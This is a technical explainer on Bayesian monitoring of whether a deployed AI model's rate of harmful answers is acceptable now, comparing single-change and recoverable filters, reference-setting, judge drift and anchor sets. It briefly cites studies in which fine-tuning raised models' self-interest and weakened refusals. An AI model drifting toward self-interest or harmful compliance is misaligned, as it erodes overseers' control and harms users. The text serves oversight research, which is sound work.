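# Estimating the Probability That a Deployed AI Model Is Behaving Acceptably Now: Bayesian Monitoring Across Updates, Patches and Rollbacks

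## Why "is it acceptable now?" differs from "has it ever changed?"

Statistical process control is the branch of statistics for monitoring a running process. An operator samples the output at intervals, compares the samples with what the process produced when it was working properly, and investigates if the two stop matching. Factories have used these methods for about a century, and people who oversee hospitals and computer networks have since adopted them. The methods also apply to an AI model in public use, where the process is the model answering requests and the quantity to monitor is how often it answers badly, for instance by helping with something it should refuse.

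An operator might want to know whether the model's behaviour has ever gone wrong since launch, or whether it is acceptable now. Until somebody repairs the model, the answer to one question determines the answer to the other. After the first successful repair it no longer does, because a model that went bad on Tuesday and was fixed on Thursday has changed but is acceptable now. Most of the classical theory deals with the first question. Ross (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, addresses the second by computing the current-status probability, which is the probability that the process is acceptable now, given all the data so far.

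### Control charts and Bayes' rule

The basic tool of the field is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. IEEE's *Control charts* describes the standard layout, which plots a measurement against time, with a centre line at the process average and control limits three standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits raises an alarm. Suppose an operator sends a model 500 test prompts a day, and 1% of the answers are bad when it is working normally. The centre line is at 5 bad answers, the standard deviation is about 2.2 and the upper limit is 11.7, so twelve or more bad answers in one day raise an alarm.

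The 1% needs a source. The textbook chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* describes a reference phase (Phase I), in which the analyst calculates preliminary limits from existing data and checks whether the process was "in control", the field's term for operating acceptably. In the monitoring phase (Phase II) that follows, the analyst compares each new batch with those limits as it arrives.

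Halme and Koivunen (2026) point out in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that Shewhart's chart uses only the latest point to make each decision, so small changes can take a long time to show. If the bad-answer rate in the example doubled to 2%, the chart would raise an alarm on only about three days in ten. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence over time instead. Page's cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total that rises when the data look bad, falls when they look good and never drops below zero. The chart raises an alarm when the total crosses a set threshold.

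Bayes' rule also adds evidence up, but its output is a probability. It is easiest to use with odds:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The prior odds express what the operator believed before the new data. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the data are under the two hypotheses. If the operator is 95% sure that the model is acceptable, the odds that it is bad are 1 to 19. Suppose today's batch contains nine bad answers. That count is about 3.5 times as probable at a 2% rate as at a 1% rate, so the odds of "bad" rise to 3.5 to 19. The probability that the model is acceptable therefore falls from 95% to 84%. The Shewhart chart would not have raised an alarm at nine. A second day with nine bad answers would lower the probability to 61%.

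### What changes in a deployed model

A deployed AI model has several parts that its developer can change separately. The weights are the numbers the network learned in training, and fine-tuning changes them. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the network receives before every conversation. Classifiers, usually smaller models, screen requests and answers and block some of them. Routing determines which of several networks handles a request, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much intermediate reasoning the network produces before it answers. Changing any of these can affect the rate of bad answers, even if the product's name stays the same.

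Many of these changes are also easy to undo. Restoring last week's system prompt can take minutes, far less time than re-tooling a factory. But it doesn't guarantee last week's behaviour, since someone may have altered a classifier in the meantime. A rollback gives the operator a reason to expect recovery, but they still need test results to confirm it.

A deployed model might be monitored by its developer or by an outsider, such as a business customer or an auditor. The developer has a dated release log of fine-tunes, patches, prompt changes and rollbacks, so can largely tell from it whether the system has changed, but still has to find out whether behaviour is acceptable after the latest change. The outsider sees only the model's answers and may face silent (unannounced) updates. They would like to know both whether the model has changed and whether it is behaving acceptably now, but they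 decide whether to keep using it based on its current behaviour.

### The single-change model

The standard Bayesian treatment, called the single-change model, assumes that the process starts out acceptable, becomes unacceptable at one unknown moment, and stays that way. It needs a prior on the moment of change, usually the geometric distribution, under which an unchanged process has the same chance $\rho$, called the hazard, of changing at every step. With a hazard of 0.01 per day, the operator expects the change after about a hundred days, but with wide uncertainty.

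With known good and bad rates, the calculation fits on one line. Let $W_t$ be the odds, after batch $t$, that the change has already happened, and let $L_t$ be the likelihood ratio of batch $t$, bad over acceptable. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, give a recursion which, rewritten as odds, becomes

$$W_t = \frac{W_{t-1} + \rho}{1-\rho}\, L_t .$$

The fraction accounts for the chance that the change happened since the last batch. Multiplying by $L_t$ applies Bayes' rule. The probability that no change has happened yet is $1/(1+W_t)$.

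In practice nobody knows the bad rate in advance. Ross handles this by assigning a weight to "no change yet" and to each possible change date. The weight on "no change yet" is the prior probability that no change has happened so far, times the probability of all the batches under the reference. The weight on "it changed after batch $j$" is the prior probability of that date, times the probability of the first $j$ batches under the reference, times the probability of the later ones under bad behaviour. That last factor is averaged over a range of bad rates the operator chose beforehand. Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities.

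Neither version has a transition from "changed" back to "unchanged", so within the model, having ever changed and being bad now are the same event.

On a production line that is a sensible simplification. Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, quote Page's account of what follows an alarm: "the production may be suspended and a machine reset." The chart then returns to zero and a new episode begins, with a single change still to come. Bather (1967), in *On a Quickest Detection Problem*, similarly describes a scheme in which an alarm triggers a thorough inspection. The process ends if the inspectors find the fault, and observation resumes at once if they don't. Because the inspection establishes whether there is a fault, the statistical method never has to estimate whether the fault has gone.

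### When the process keeps running

Hospitals don't work this way. If a hospital's performance appears to have deteriorated, the regulator is unlikely to close it, as both Gandy and Lau and Ross observe. Managers change something while patients keep arriving, and then need to know whether the change worked. A popular AI model is similar. Its developer can withdraw it in an emergency, but usually patches a fault while the model stays in service.

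Gandy and Lau show what goes wrong with a simulation of 100 time points in which the process is bad from time 20 to time 60. A CUSUM that restarts after each alarm signals at times 33, 37, 49 and 56. It then stops signalling, but it also goes silent between alarms during the bad period, so the silence doesn't show that the period has ended. Without restarts, the total climbs so high during the bad period that the signal lasts until time 86. To remedy this, they cap the total, and the signal then runs from time 33 to time 66.

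The single-change probability has the same trouble as the uncapped chart. Take the 500-prompt example again, with known rates of 1% and 2% and a hazard of 0.01 per day. The model gives 5 bad answers a day for thirty days. A faulty patch then doubles that to 10 a day for ten days, until a rollback on day 41 brings it back to 5. (The data are invented and perfectly regular, to keep the arithmetic clean.)

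| Day | Has it ever changed? | Acceptable now? | Computed probability of "no change yet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No | Yes | 99.7% |
| 33 | Yes | No | 16% |
| 40 | Yes | No | below 0.001% |
| 45 | Yes | Yes | 0.05% |
| 50 | Yes | Yes | 52% |
| 52 | Yes | Yes | 96% |

The probability is useful up to day 40. The AI model is bad, and the probability drops below one half on the third bad day, though no single batch would have crossed Shewhart's limit. After the rollback, the probability becomes misleading. On day 45, after five clean batches, it still looks like near-certainty that the AI model is bad. By day 52 it has recovered, but it now represents 96% confidence that the faulty patch never did any harm. The statistical model allows only two possibilities, "never changed" and "still bad", and as good batches accumulate, the first becomes less implausible than the second.

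So a reader who took the number as a statement about today would get the right answer about ten days late, and later still after a longer fault. After thirty bad days, the same calculation needs thirty-six good days to bring the probability back above one half. If the calculation also allows a 0.01 daily chance of recovery, the probability rises above one half on the third good day, because the odds against the model can no longer grow without limit. Allowing for recovery limits those odds in roughly the way that Gandy and Lau's cap limits the CUSUM.

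Thin data cause a separate problem. If results on the test prompts don't differ between good and bad behaviour, the probability of "no change yet" after $k$ steps is $(1-\rho)^k$, where $\rho$ is the hazard per step, as Ford, James and Molloy (2019) note in *On the Informativeness of Measurements in Shiryaev's Bayesian Quickest Change Detection*. With a hazard of 0.01 per day, it falls to 37% after 100 days and to 5% after 300, whatever the model does. These may be reasonable probabilities that the model has never changed, but they are absurd as probabilities that it is behaving acceptably today if people keep repairing it.

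The calculation can fail in a similar way when the data carry a little information. Ford and colleagues prove that if the average evidence per observation (the relative entropy between good and bad data) is below $\log\frac{1}{1-\rho}$, then once the probability of "no change" has fallen low enough, it tends to keep falling even when nothing has changed. They simulated 1,000 sequences of 5,000 observations each, with no change and a hazard of 0.05. When the shift they were looking for was smaller than about 0.32 standard deviations, the calculation typically ended up assigning a high probability to a change that had not happened. The evidence in the 500-prompt example is far above the limit, but a monitor that sent only three prompts a day would fall below it, and four would just clear it. Ford and colleagues attribute the effect to the one-way structure of the statistical model.

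### From Girshick and Rubin to Ross

Bayesian quality control models have included repair from the start. *A Bayes Approach to a Quality Control Model* (Girshick and Rubin, 1952) studied a production process with four possible states, two of which were repair states. *Remarks on Bayesian Control Charts* (Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi, 2017) restates their rule in modern terms as stopping for repair exactly when the posterior probability of the bad state exceeds a fixed limit. But in their setting the operator takes the machine out of production to repair it, whereas an AI developer who patches a live service has no such clear break between operation and repair.

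Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, gave the theory for detecting a single change. For a given tolerance of false alarms, the method with the shortest average delay is to track the posterior probability that the change has happened and act when it reaches a critical level. Bather showed that, in the continuous-time version of the problem, an operator who accepts $N$ false alarms on average should inspect once the probability reaches $1/(N+1)$. Bather then replaced the tolerance with explicit costs for inspection and delay.

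Later Bayesian charts mostly added detail about costs and kinds of fault. In *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes*, Wang and Lee (2012) allow several bad states, each with its own cost, but keep what they call the widely accepted assumption that a bad process stays bad until someone acts. They also repeat the common claim that Taylor's work in the 1960s showed non-Bayesian charts to be inferior, but Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi went back to Taylor's papers and found nearly the opposite. Girshick and Rubin's rule is optimal when the operator inspects every item, but Taylor had produced a counterexample for the case where the operator inspects only some. Anyone who tests a deployed model is in the second case. A fixed limit on the posterior probability may still be a good rule there, but this line of work doesn't prove that it is the best one.

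Gandy and Lau, who use a non-Bayesian method, came close to asking whether a process is acceptable now. Their method limits false alarms on streams that have been in control since the start, or since the chart was last at zero. They say that ideally an alarm would count as false whenever the process is in control at that moment, but that their guarantee doesn't cover this definition.

Ross models a recoverable process, one that can leave the acceptable state, return to it and leave again. The calculation updates the probability that the process is acceptable now after every observation. The reference stays fixed, so a slow decline can't change what counts as normal. In a second version, for behaviour that drifts, the operator sets a range of tolerable values in advance. The evidence for both versions comes from simulated data and from laboratory measurements of white wine, which Ross arranged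 into artificial sequences of better and worse batches. Nobody appears to have published a trial on a deployed language model.

The following sections begin with how to decide what counts as acceptable behaviour and measure a reference, which an operator does before calculating any probability. They then explain the calculation, first for a model that switches between good and bad behaviour and then for one that drifts, along with how to include the release log and use an alarm threshold to decide when to act. The operator needs to choose the priors and the reference sample size before monitoring starts, but these are discussed after alarms because they are easier to choose sensibly after seeing how they affect the alarms. The remaining sections cover how well test results reflect behaviour in real use, and when a sequential test or a plain change detector would serve the operator better.

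## Defining acceptable behaviour and measuring a reference

The 500-prompt example assumed that someone could identify bad answers and that 1% was their normal rate. An operator has to settle both points before a probability of "acceptable" means anything. "Acceptable" needs a numerical definition, such as "the model complies with clearly harmful requests at most 2% of the time". That definition depends on a behaviour, a rule for recognising it, a set of requests and a limit, and changing any of these can change whether the same model counts as acceptable.

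### Choosing what to count

A single safety score can barely move while one of the behaviours it covers gets much worse. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open model on subtly harmful medical advice and then tested seven kinds of behaviour. The share of good answers across all seven fell by 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise. On questions about self-interest (whether the model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't need), it fell by about 18 points. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, got a similar result for topics, using a partly simulated stream in which quality declined mildly on only one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never raised an alarm, but one that tallied each topic separately raised one on the same testing budget.

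Each behaviour needs its own rate and its own limit. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a tolerated probability for each class of critical failure, to be met for every affected group as well as on average. Suppose one harmful request in ten is in a language other than English. A model that complies with 1% of the English ones and 11% of the others averages 2%, so it would meet an overall limit of 2% despite its much higher rate in other languages. *RADE* adds that operators benefit from loose limits, so they shouldn't set them alone and should at least publish them with reasons. Some limits also have to come in pairs. A model could meet a limit on harmful compliance by refusing everything, so it also needs a limit on refusing harmless requests.

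The scoring rule has to cover awkward cases, such as a partial answer with a warning attached. Kaplan counts hedged and conditional answers as bad, and a more lenient rule would give a lower rate of bad answers for the same model. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate always depends on the prompts, the scoring rule and the way the tester samples answers, as well as on the model. The operator should therefore record these test conditions and keep them fixed, along with settings such as the amount of reasoning, which made a large difference in Kaplan's tests. The hardware also matters a little, since Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances.

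Abbas and colleagues recommend using one persistent set of prompts and one fresh set. The persistent set lets the operator compare two versions question by question. Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that this is more precise than comparing two averages. The fresh set helps detect a model that has improved only on the familiar questions. Kaplan also advises writing questions on which the model's initial rate is well away from 0% and 100%, so that the rate can move in either direction. That is good advice for comparing versions, but an operator with an absolute limit also needs representative prompts, because a rate on deliberately difficult questions can't show whether the model stays under 2% on ordinary ones.

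### The limit on the rate and the threshold for an alarm

The acceptable region is the set of true behaviour rates that the operator will tolerate. For a single harmful behaviour, Ross writes it as $A = [0, U]$, where $U$ might be 2%. For several behaviours, it can be a box with a separate limit for each behaviour, or a more complicated shape. For example, an operator might tolerate more refusals of harmless requests only if harmful compliance is very low.

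The region applies to the true rate, meaning the rate the model would show over an unlimited number of answers under the same conditions. Nobody can observe that, so the monitor computes the probability that the true rate lies in the region, and raises an alarm when this probability drops below a separate number, the alarm threshold. Suppose an operator with a 2% limit tests 500 answers, having started with no opinion about the rate (a flat prior):

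| Bad answers in 500 | Observed rate | Probability that the true rate is at most 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2% | 87% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 42% |
| 14 | 2.8% | 8% |

With the limit set at 2%, it would take ten bad answers to raise an alarm if the alarm threshold is 50%, and fourteen if it is 10%.

An operator who wants earlier warnings should raise the alarm threshold, but it is easy to change the limit by mistake. If they tighten the limit to 1%, the monitor will treat a model with a true rate of 1.5% as unacceptable, and more data will only strengthen that conclusion.

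The limit must also be testable with the data available. Kaur compares a harm rate of 1% with one of 0.5% and finds that 458 answers without a failure shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. The number needed is inversely proportional to the rate, so the same shift between 0.01% and 0.005% takes about 46,000 failure-free answers. A limit of 0.01% may be right for a catastrophic behaviour, but collecting that many answers at 500 prompts a day would take about three months.

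### Fixed, rolling and absolute standards

An operator can compare the current model with a fixed reference version, with the version just before it, or with an absolute limit. These standards often disagree, even for someone who knows the true rates exactly:

| Harmful compliance | Same as the launch version? | At most 0.5 points worse than the previous version? | At most 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
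| Stays at 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rises from 1% to 6% in ten equal updates | No | Yes, every time | No, from the third update |
| Falls from 1% to 0.2% in one update | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stays at 3% from launch | Yes | Yes | No |

The rolling comparison does worst in the second row. Each update loses only the half-point that the rule allows, and after ten of them the model has lost five points without failing a check. Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep, where each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software, with a tolerance of 5 points on both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). In the simulation, a manufacturer proposed updates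 that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. When each update was compared with the last approved version, both measures ended up well below where they started.

Forbidding any detectable loss only partly solves this, because small losses are hard to detect. If an operator tests two versions on 500 independent prompts each, and their true rates are 1% and 1.5%, the measured difference has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so most such losses would go undetected.

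Always comparing updates with the launch version worked worst in another of the simulations, where the proposed updates got steadily better for a while and then alternated between decline and improvement. An update could lose all the progress made since launch and still pass. The rolling policy gave the best average performance. The paper's recommended policies compare each update with all previously approved versions, which prevented the creep in the first simulation and kept most of the gains in this one. AI operators should probably change the reference only by deliberate decision, and only to a version that has proved better.

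Ross keeps the reference fixed, which prevents a gradual decline from raising the failure rate treated as normal. Ross represents the estimate of that rate from the reference phase as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an unknown proportion. With a flat prior and 50 bad answers among 5,000, this distribution has a mean of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. (The section on priors discusses how many reference answers are enough.) If the operator then added each day's 500 answers to the reference while the true failure rate climbed steadily from 1% to 4% over thirty days, the new answers would include about 375 bad ones. The reference rate would rise to 2.1%, more than double its original value.

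A fixed reference can also flag an improvement, as in the third row of the table, when the monitor measures only the size of a change. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) compares response distributions using total variation distance, which for a pass-or-fail test is the absolute difference between the two rates. The distance is 0.04 whether harmful compliance falls from 5% to 1% or rises from 5% to 9%. Garcia-Lorite and Merino note that such a distance can't show whether a change is desirable, and offer the total probability of undesirable outcomes as an alternative. In Ross's method, the operator can avoid the problem by choosing a prior for bad behaviour that covers only rates worse than the reference.

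Only the absolute limit represents what the operator will tolerate. It would permit a rise from 0.2% to 1.8%. A developer might well want to investigate such a rise, but it shows that behaviour has changed, not that it is unacceptable. The fixed reference is still useful because measuring a difference between two versions is easier than measuring a rate correctly. Ross uses a fixed reference for recoverable processes and an absolute limit for drifting ones.

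### How precisely can anyone measure this?

Kaplan's instrument is the most thorough attempt so far to measure how small a change in a language model's behaviour a test can detect. Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which can't. The test used 30 stems on self-interest and 30 on accepting oversight. A stem is a question designed to reveal one tendency, such as whether the model accepts being shut down. Another model rewrote each stem in six ways. The test also included 35 single questions from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A judge, meaning an AI model or classifier that scores another model's answers, labelled every reply.

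To measure the noise, Kaplan put every question to every version of a model twice. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so any gap is due to chance. Across 40 versions, the gaps on self-interest averaged 0.6 points, though a typical single gap was about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. An operator can repeat this test at little expense in the reference phase, and it is worth extending to the software around the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which introduced the method, also tested a faster way of running a model that in theory does not change the distribution of its outputs. This check exposed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

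An instrument that detects no drift when nothing has changed might also miss real drift. To test this, Kaplan created drift of known strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of harmful answers. Llama's rate of good answers on self-interest fell by 19 points when three-quarters of the training answers were harmful and by 31 points when all were. With reasoning switched off, Qwen's rate fell by 5 points when a quarter were harmful, 15 at half, 30 at three-quarters and 43 when all were.

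For Qwen with reasoning on, the smallest shift on self-interest that the instrument would detect four times in five was about 3 points; about 95% of answers there were good and the results varied little. The smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 11 points in the noisier configurations and 11 to 23 points on harmful requests, which had only 35 questions. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many stems.

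That last range is a problem for anyone with a 2% limit. The instrument can detect damage from bad fine-tuning, but it would probably miss a rise in harmful compliance from 1% to 8% on the HarmBench questions. By the usual power calculation, distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate four times in five takes about 2,300 independent answers from each version. Kaplan gives about 4,000 for distinguishing 0.4% from 0.9%.

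It also means that "no significant change" is weak evidence that a model is fine. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, Llama's self-interest score was 2.2 points lower. The difference was not significant, but the 90% interval ran from a fall of 8.6 points to a rise of 4.2. Kaplan's earlier paper treats two versions as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lies inside a margin chosen in advance. This stricter rule is the safer way to approve a reference for a monitor.

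The tested models' own randomness accounted for 73 to 96% of the variability in a comparison, and the judge for only 2 to 16%. When Kaplan had the judge score 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. An operator with money to spend on precision should therefore add more questions before paying for a better judge.

Kaplan's choice of reference is harder to apply to a deployed model. The study mostly compares harmful fine-tunes with a fine-tune on correct advice, to isolate the effect of the harmful content. But fine-tuning on correct advice itself lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points, and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off. An operator judging whether behaviour is acceptable has to count that loss, whatever caused it, so their reference should be a version they have approved.

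### Why six paraphrases are not six observations

Test sets often contain families of similar prompts, because it is much easier to reword a question than to invent a new one. If a model mishandles one wording, it will probably mishandle others, so each extra wording adds less information than a new question would. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\,r,$$

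where $m$ is the number of prompts in each family and $r$ is the correlation between results within a family.

Suppose the 500 daily prompts are 100 scenarios in five wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same scenario. The design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$, so the batch carries about as much information as 167 independent prompts. In the earlier example, nine bad answers had a likelihood ratio of 3.5, which cut the probability of "acceptable" from 95% to 84%. With a third of the information, a rough correction is to take the cube root of 3.5, which is about 1.5, and the probability falls only to 93%. A monitor that ignores the clustering will overstate the evidence every day, and the errors compound.

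Real design effects can be larger than this. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. In Kaplan's self-interest comparisons, the design effect ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 and was largest where behaviour had shifted most, because answers to different wordings of the same question tended to go bad together. Kaplan accounts for this by resampling whole stems when computing intervals. An operator can do the same with reference data to estimate the design effect and scale down the evidence from each batch accordingly.

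Scoring the same answer repeatedly helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

### When the judge is wrong, or changes

Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't have to be accurate to detect drift, because its errors cancel when it scores both versions in the same way. This is mostly right. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of good answers does so both before and after the change. But a judge that misses some bad answers understates the difference between versions. On a set of medical answers with known labels, Kaplan's judge caught 77% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged none of the correct ones, so it would report a true 10-point rise in the rate of harmful answers as 7.7 points.

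With an absolute limit nothing cancels, and the operator has to translate the limit into the judge's terms. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the formula. If $\alpha$ is the limit on the true failure rate, the limit on the judged rate is

$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha,$$

where TPR is the share of bad answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. For Kaplan's medical judge, a 2% limit becomes $0.77 \times 2\% = 1.54\%$. An operator who took the judge's figures at face value would tolerate a true rate of 2.6%.

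That calculation assumes the false-positive rate is exactly zero, which the 200 questions in Kaplan's check can't establish. Zero errors in 200 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, so the judged limit that corresponds to the operator's 2% could be anywhere between 1.5% and 3.0%. When failures are rare, nearly all the answers are good, so even a small error rate on good answers affects the judged failure rate more than anything else does. Human reviewers who check the judge should therefore label a large number of ordinary good answers as well as bad ones. Feng, Shen and colleagues use such a labelled set to estimate both rates, then tighten the limit to allow for the uncertainty in the estimates.

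All of this assumes that the judge stays the same, but judges are usually AI models too, and their suppliers update them. Suppose 1% of answers are bad, and the judge flags 90% of those and no good answers, so the judged rate is 0.9%. If an update then makes the judge also flag 1% of good answers, the judged rate rises to about 1.9%. The monitor would show the rate of bad answers doubling even though the model hadn't changed.

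The operator also cannot predict whether an update to the judge will raise or lower its scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) replaced three judges with newer models from the same families and had them score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient. The new Gemma judge was stricter on a specially constructed test set, but not clearly so on ordinary proposals. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote a different and relevant comment on each. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) likewise found that successive releases of a judge were not interchangeable.

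Li's remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled answers that the current judge re-scores at regular intervals. Changes to the monitored model can't affect these answers, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. In Li's experiments, this method detected a switch of judge version in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the monitored system. A harsher scoring prompt also set off the main alarm, which made attribution harder, but the method was still correct in 110 of 120 runs. The anchors have to accumulate evidence faster than the main monitor, or the operator may start rolling back a model that is behaving acceptably before learning that the judge has changed.

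The size of the anchor set also matters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes a check with 12 fixed essays, which is enough to expose a judge that has stopped working. Zhang and Yang use about 200 scoring calls to decide whether to recalibrate a new judge, re-score the old material or reject the judge. But if an update causes one extra false flag per hundred answers, there is a 13% chance that none will appear among 200 good anchors. A developer who has kept all 5,000 reference answers can detect the fault more reliably by running them through the new judge, since it would produce about 50 extra flags. The new scores then replace the old reference, while the answers stay the same.

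## Computing the probability when a model can go bad and recover

Once the operator has a reference and a rule for spotting bad answers, they can update the probability that the model is acceptable now after every batch. The calculation is a filter, a procedure that revises beliefs about a hidden, changing state after each observation. Here the state is whether the model is acceptable or bad, and the observation is the number of bad answers in the batch.

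The simplest version assumes the operator knows both failure rates exactly, so the arithmetic fits on a line or two. Ross's full method uses the same steps but requires keeping track of more quantities.

### The filter with known rates

Let $p_{t-1}$ be the probability that the model was acceptable at the last batch. It may have changed state since then, in either direction. Let $h_0$ be the hazard of an acceptable model going bad before the next batch, and $h_1$ the hazard of a bad model recovering. Before looking at the new results, the probability that the model is acceptable is

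$$\hat p_t = (1-h_0)\,p_{t-1} + h_1\,(1-p_{t-1}).$$

The operator then counts the bad answers, $y_t$, and applies Bayes' rule. If $f_0(y_t)$ is the probability of that count from an acceptable model and $f_1(y_t)$ its probability from a bad one, then

$$p_t = \frac{\hat p_t\, f_0(y_t)}{\hat p_t\, f_0(y_t) + (1-\hat p_t)\, f_1(y_t)}.$$

Dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities of "acceptable" and "bad" add up to 1. The next day, the operator starts from $p_t$ and doesn't need the old data, because $p_t$ already contains all the information in that data about the current state.

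In terms of $W_t$, the odds that the model is bad, and $L_t$, the likelihood ratio of the batch, the two steps combine into

$$W_t = \frac{h_0 + (1-h_1)\,W_{t-1}}{(1-h_0) + h_1 W_{t-1}}\; L_t .$$

Setting $h_1$ to zero gives the single-change recursion. Ford and colleagues derive the single-change probability this way, as a two-state filter with no return to the first state.

In the 500-prompt example the rates are 1% and 2%, so the likelihood ratio is

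$$L_t = 2^{\,y_t}\left(\frac{0.98}{0.99}\right)^{500-y_t}.$$

Each bad answer doubles the odds that the model is bad, and each good answer lowers them by about 1%. The two effects cancel out at just over seven bad answers. With ten bad answers, the odds end up about 7.1 times what they were, and with five, about 0.21 times.

In the earlier example, with both hazards at 0.01, the probability that the model is acceptable is 99.7% after thirty days with five bad answers each. Allowing for an overnight change lowers it to 98.7%, which is odds of 0.0128 that the model is bad. The ten bad answers on day 31, the first day after the faulty patch, raise those odds to 0.0905, and the probability falls to 91.7%. An acceptable model will produce ten or more bad answers on about 3% of days, so a fall of this size is not alarming. If the next batch had contained five bad answers, the probability would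 have risen back to 98%.

In *Quickest Detection of Intermittent Signals With Application to Vision Based Aircraft Detection*, James, Ford and Molloy (2018) applied this filter to detecting other aircraft by camera, where the aircraft can pass in and out of view. In one simulation, the anomaly began at step 600 and both hazards were 0.01. The recoverable filter and the single-change version both crossed the alarm threshold at step 617, but the single-change version had already raised a false alarm at step 223. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the recoverable filter gave a better trade-off between delay and false alarms. However, the study measured performance only up to the first alarm, so its results don't show how quickly the filter detects a recovery.

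### Why recovery takes three batches instead of ten

On the same data, with the faulty patch on day 31 and the rollback on day 41, the two calculations agree closely while the model is going bad, then separate:

| Day | Bad answers that day | Recoverable filter: acceptable now | Single-change model: no change yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 10 | 16% | 16% |
| 40 | 10 | 0.2% | below 0.001% |
| 41 | 5 | 5% | below 0.001% |
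| 42 | 5 | 24% | below 0.001% |
| 43 | 5 | 61% | 0.002% |
| 45 | 5 | 97% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 5 | 99.7% | 52% |

The recoverable filter detects a recovery quickly because of the recovery hazard. However bad the results have been, there is at least a 1% chance that the model has recovered since the last batch, so the odds that it is bad can't be higher than 99 to 1 when the next batch arrives. Even after a fault lasting a year, three batches with five bad answers each would bring the odds below 1 to 1, because they multiply them by about $0.21^3$, or 0.009.

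Under the single-change model, the odds that the AI model has gone bad can grow without limit. They reach about 5 million to 1 by day 40, and each good batch divides them by only 4.7, so it takes ten good batches to bring them back to even.

The single-change model then settles on "nothing ever changed" because it gives no weight to the true history, which includes a recovery. On day 50, the true history is that the deployed model was bad for ten days and has been fine for ten. This history makes the data about 315 million times as probable as "never changed" does, because it accounts for ten batches that are each 7.1 times as probable if the model is bad. It also needs two changes of state, which make it about 9,800 times less probable in advance with hazards of 0.01. Overall, the true history is favoured over "never changed" by about 32,000 to 1. Without it, the single-change model is left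 with "never changed" and "still bad", and every further good batch makes "still bad" less probable.

The speed of recovery depends on the recovery hazard. If the operator sets it to 0.001, the ceiling rises to 999 to 1 and a long fault takes five good batches to clear. At 0.1 it takes two, but one lucky batch during a fault, with five bad answers, would raise the probability from under 2% to 38%, compared with 5% in the table. A bad model with a 2% failure rate produces five or fewer bad answers on about one day in fifteen. The operator can do better than a constant hazard by raising it when a fix goes out, which the section on the release log covers.

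These figures assume 500 independent prompts. With the 100 scenarios in five wordings described earlier, it would take about six batches instead of three to detect the fault, and about six to detect the recovery.

If testing stops, the probability drifts towards $h_1/(h_0+h_1)$, the long-run share of time that the hazards imply the model is acceptable. With equal hazards this is 50%. If the operator starts out certain that the model is acceptable, the probability is 77% after thirty days without tests and 57% after a hundred. This behaviour is more sensible than that of the single-change probability, which falls towards zero, but after a long gap in testing the result mostly reflects the operator's assumptions about how often the model breaks and gets repaired.

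### Ross's recursion

Ross drops the assumption that the operator knows the bad rate. One fault might produce 1.5% bad answers and the next 6%, so Ross has to estimate each bad episode's rate from that episode's own data. This requires knowing when the episode began, which is also uncertain. Ross therefore tracks both when the current segment (an unbroken stretch in one state) began and whether it is acceptable or bad.

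Write $q_t(r,s)$ for the probability, after batch $t$, that the current segment began with batch $r+1$ and is in state $s$, where 0 means acceptable and 1 means bad. The current-status probability is the total over all the acceptable possibilities:

$$p_t = \sum_{r=0}^{t-1} q_t(r,0).$$

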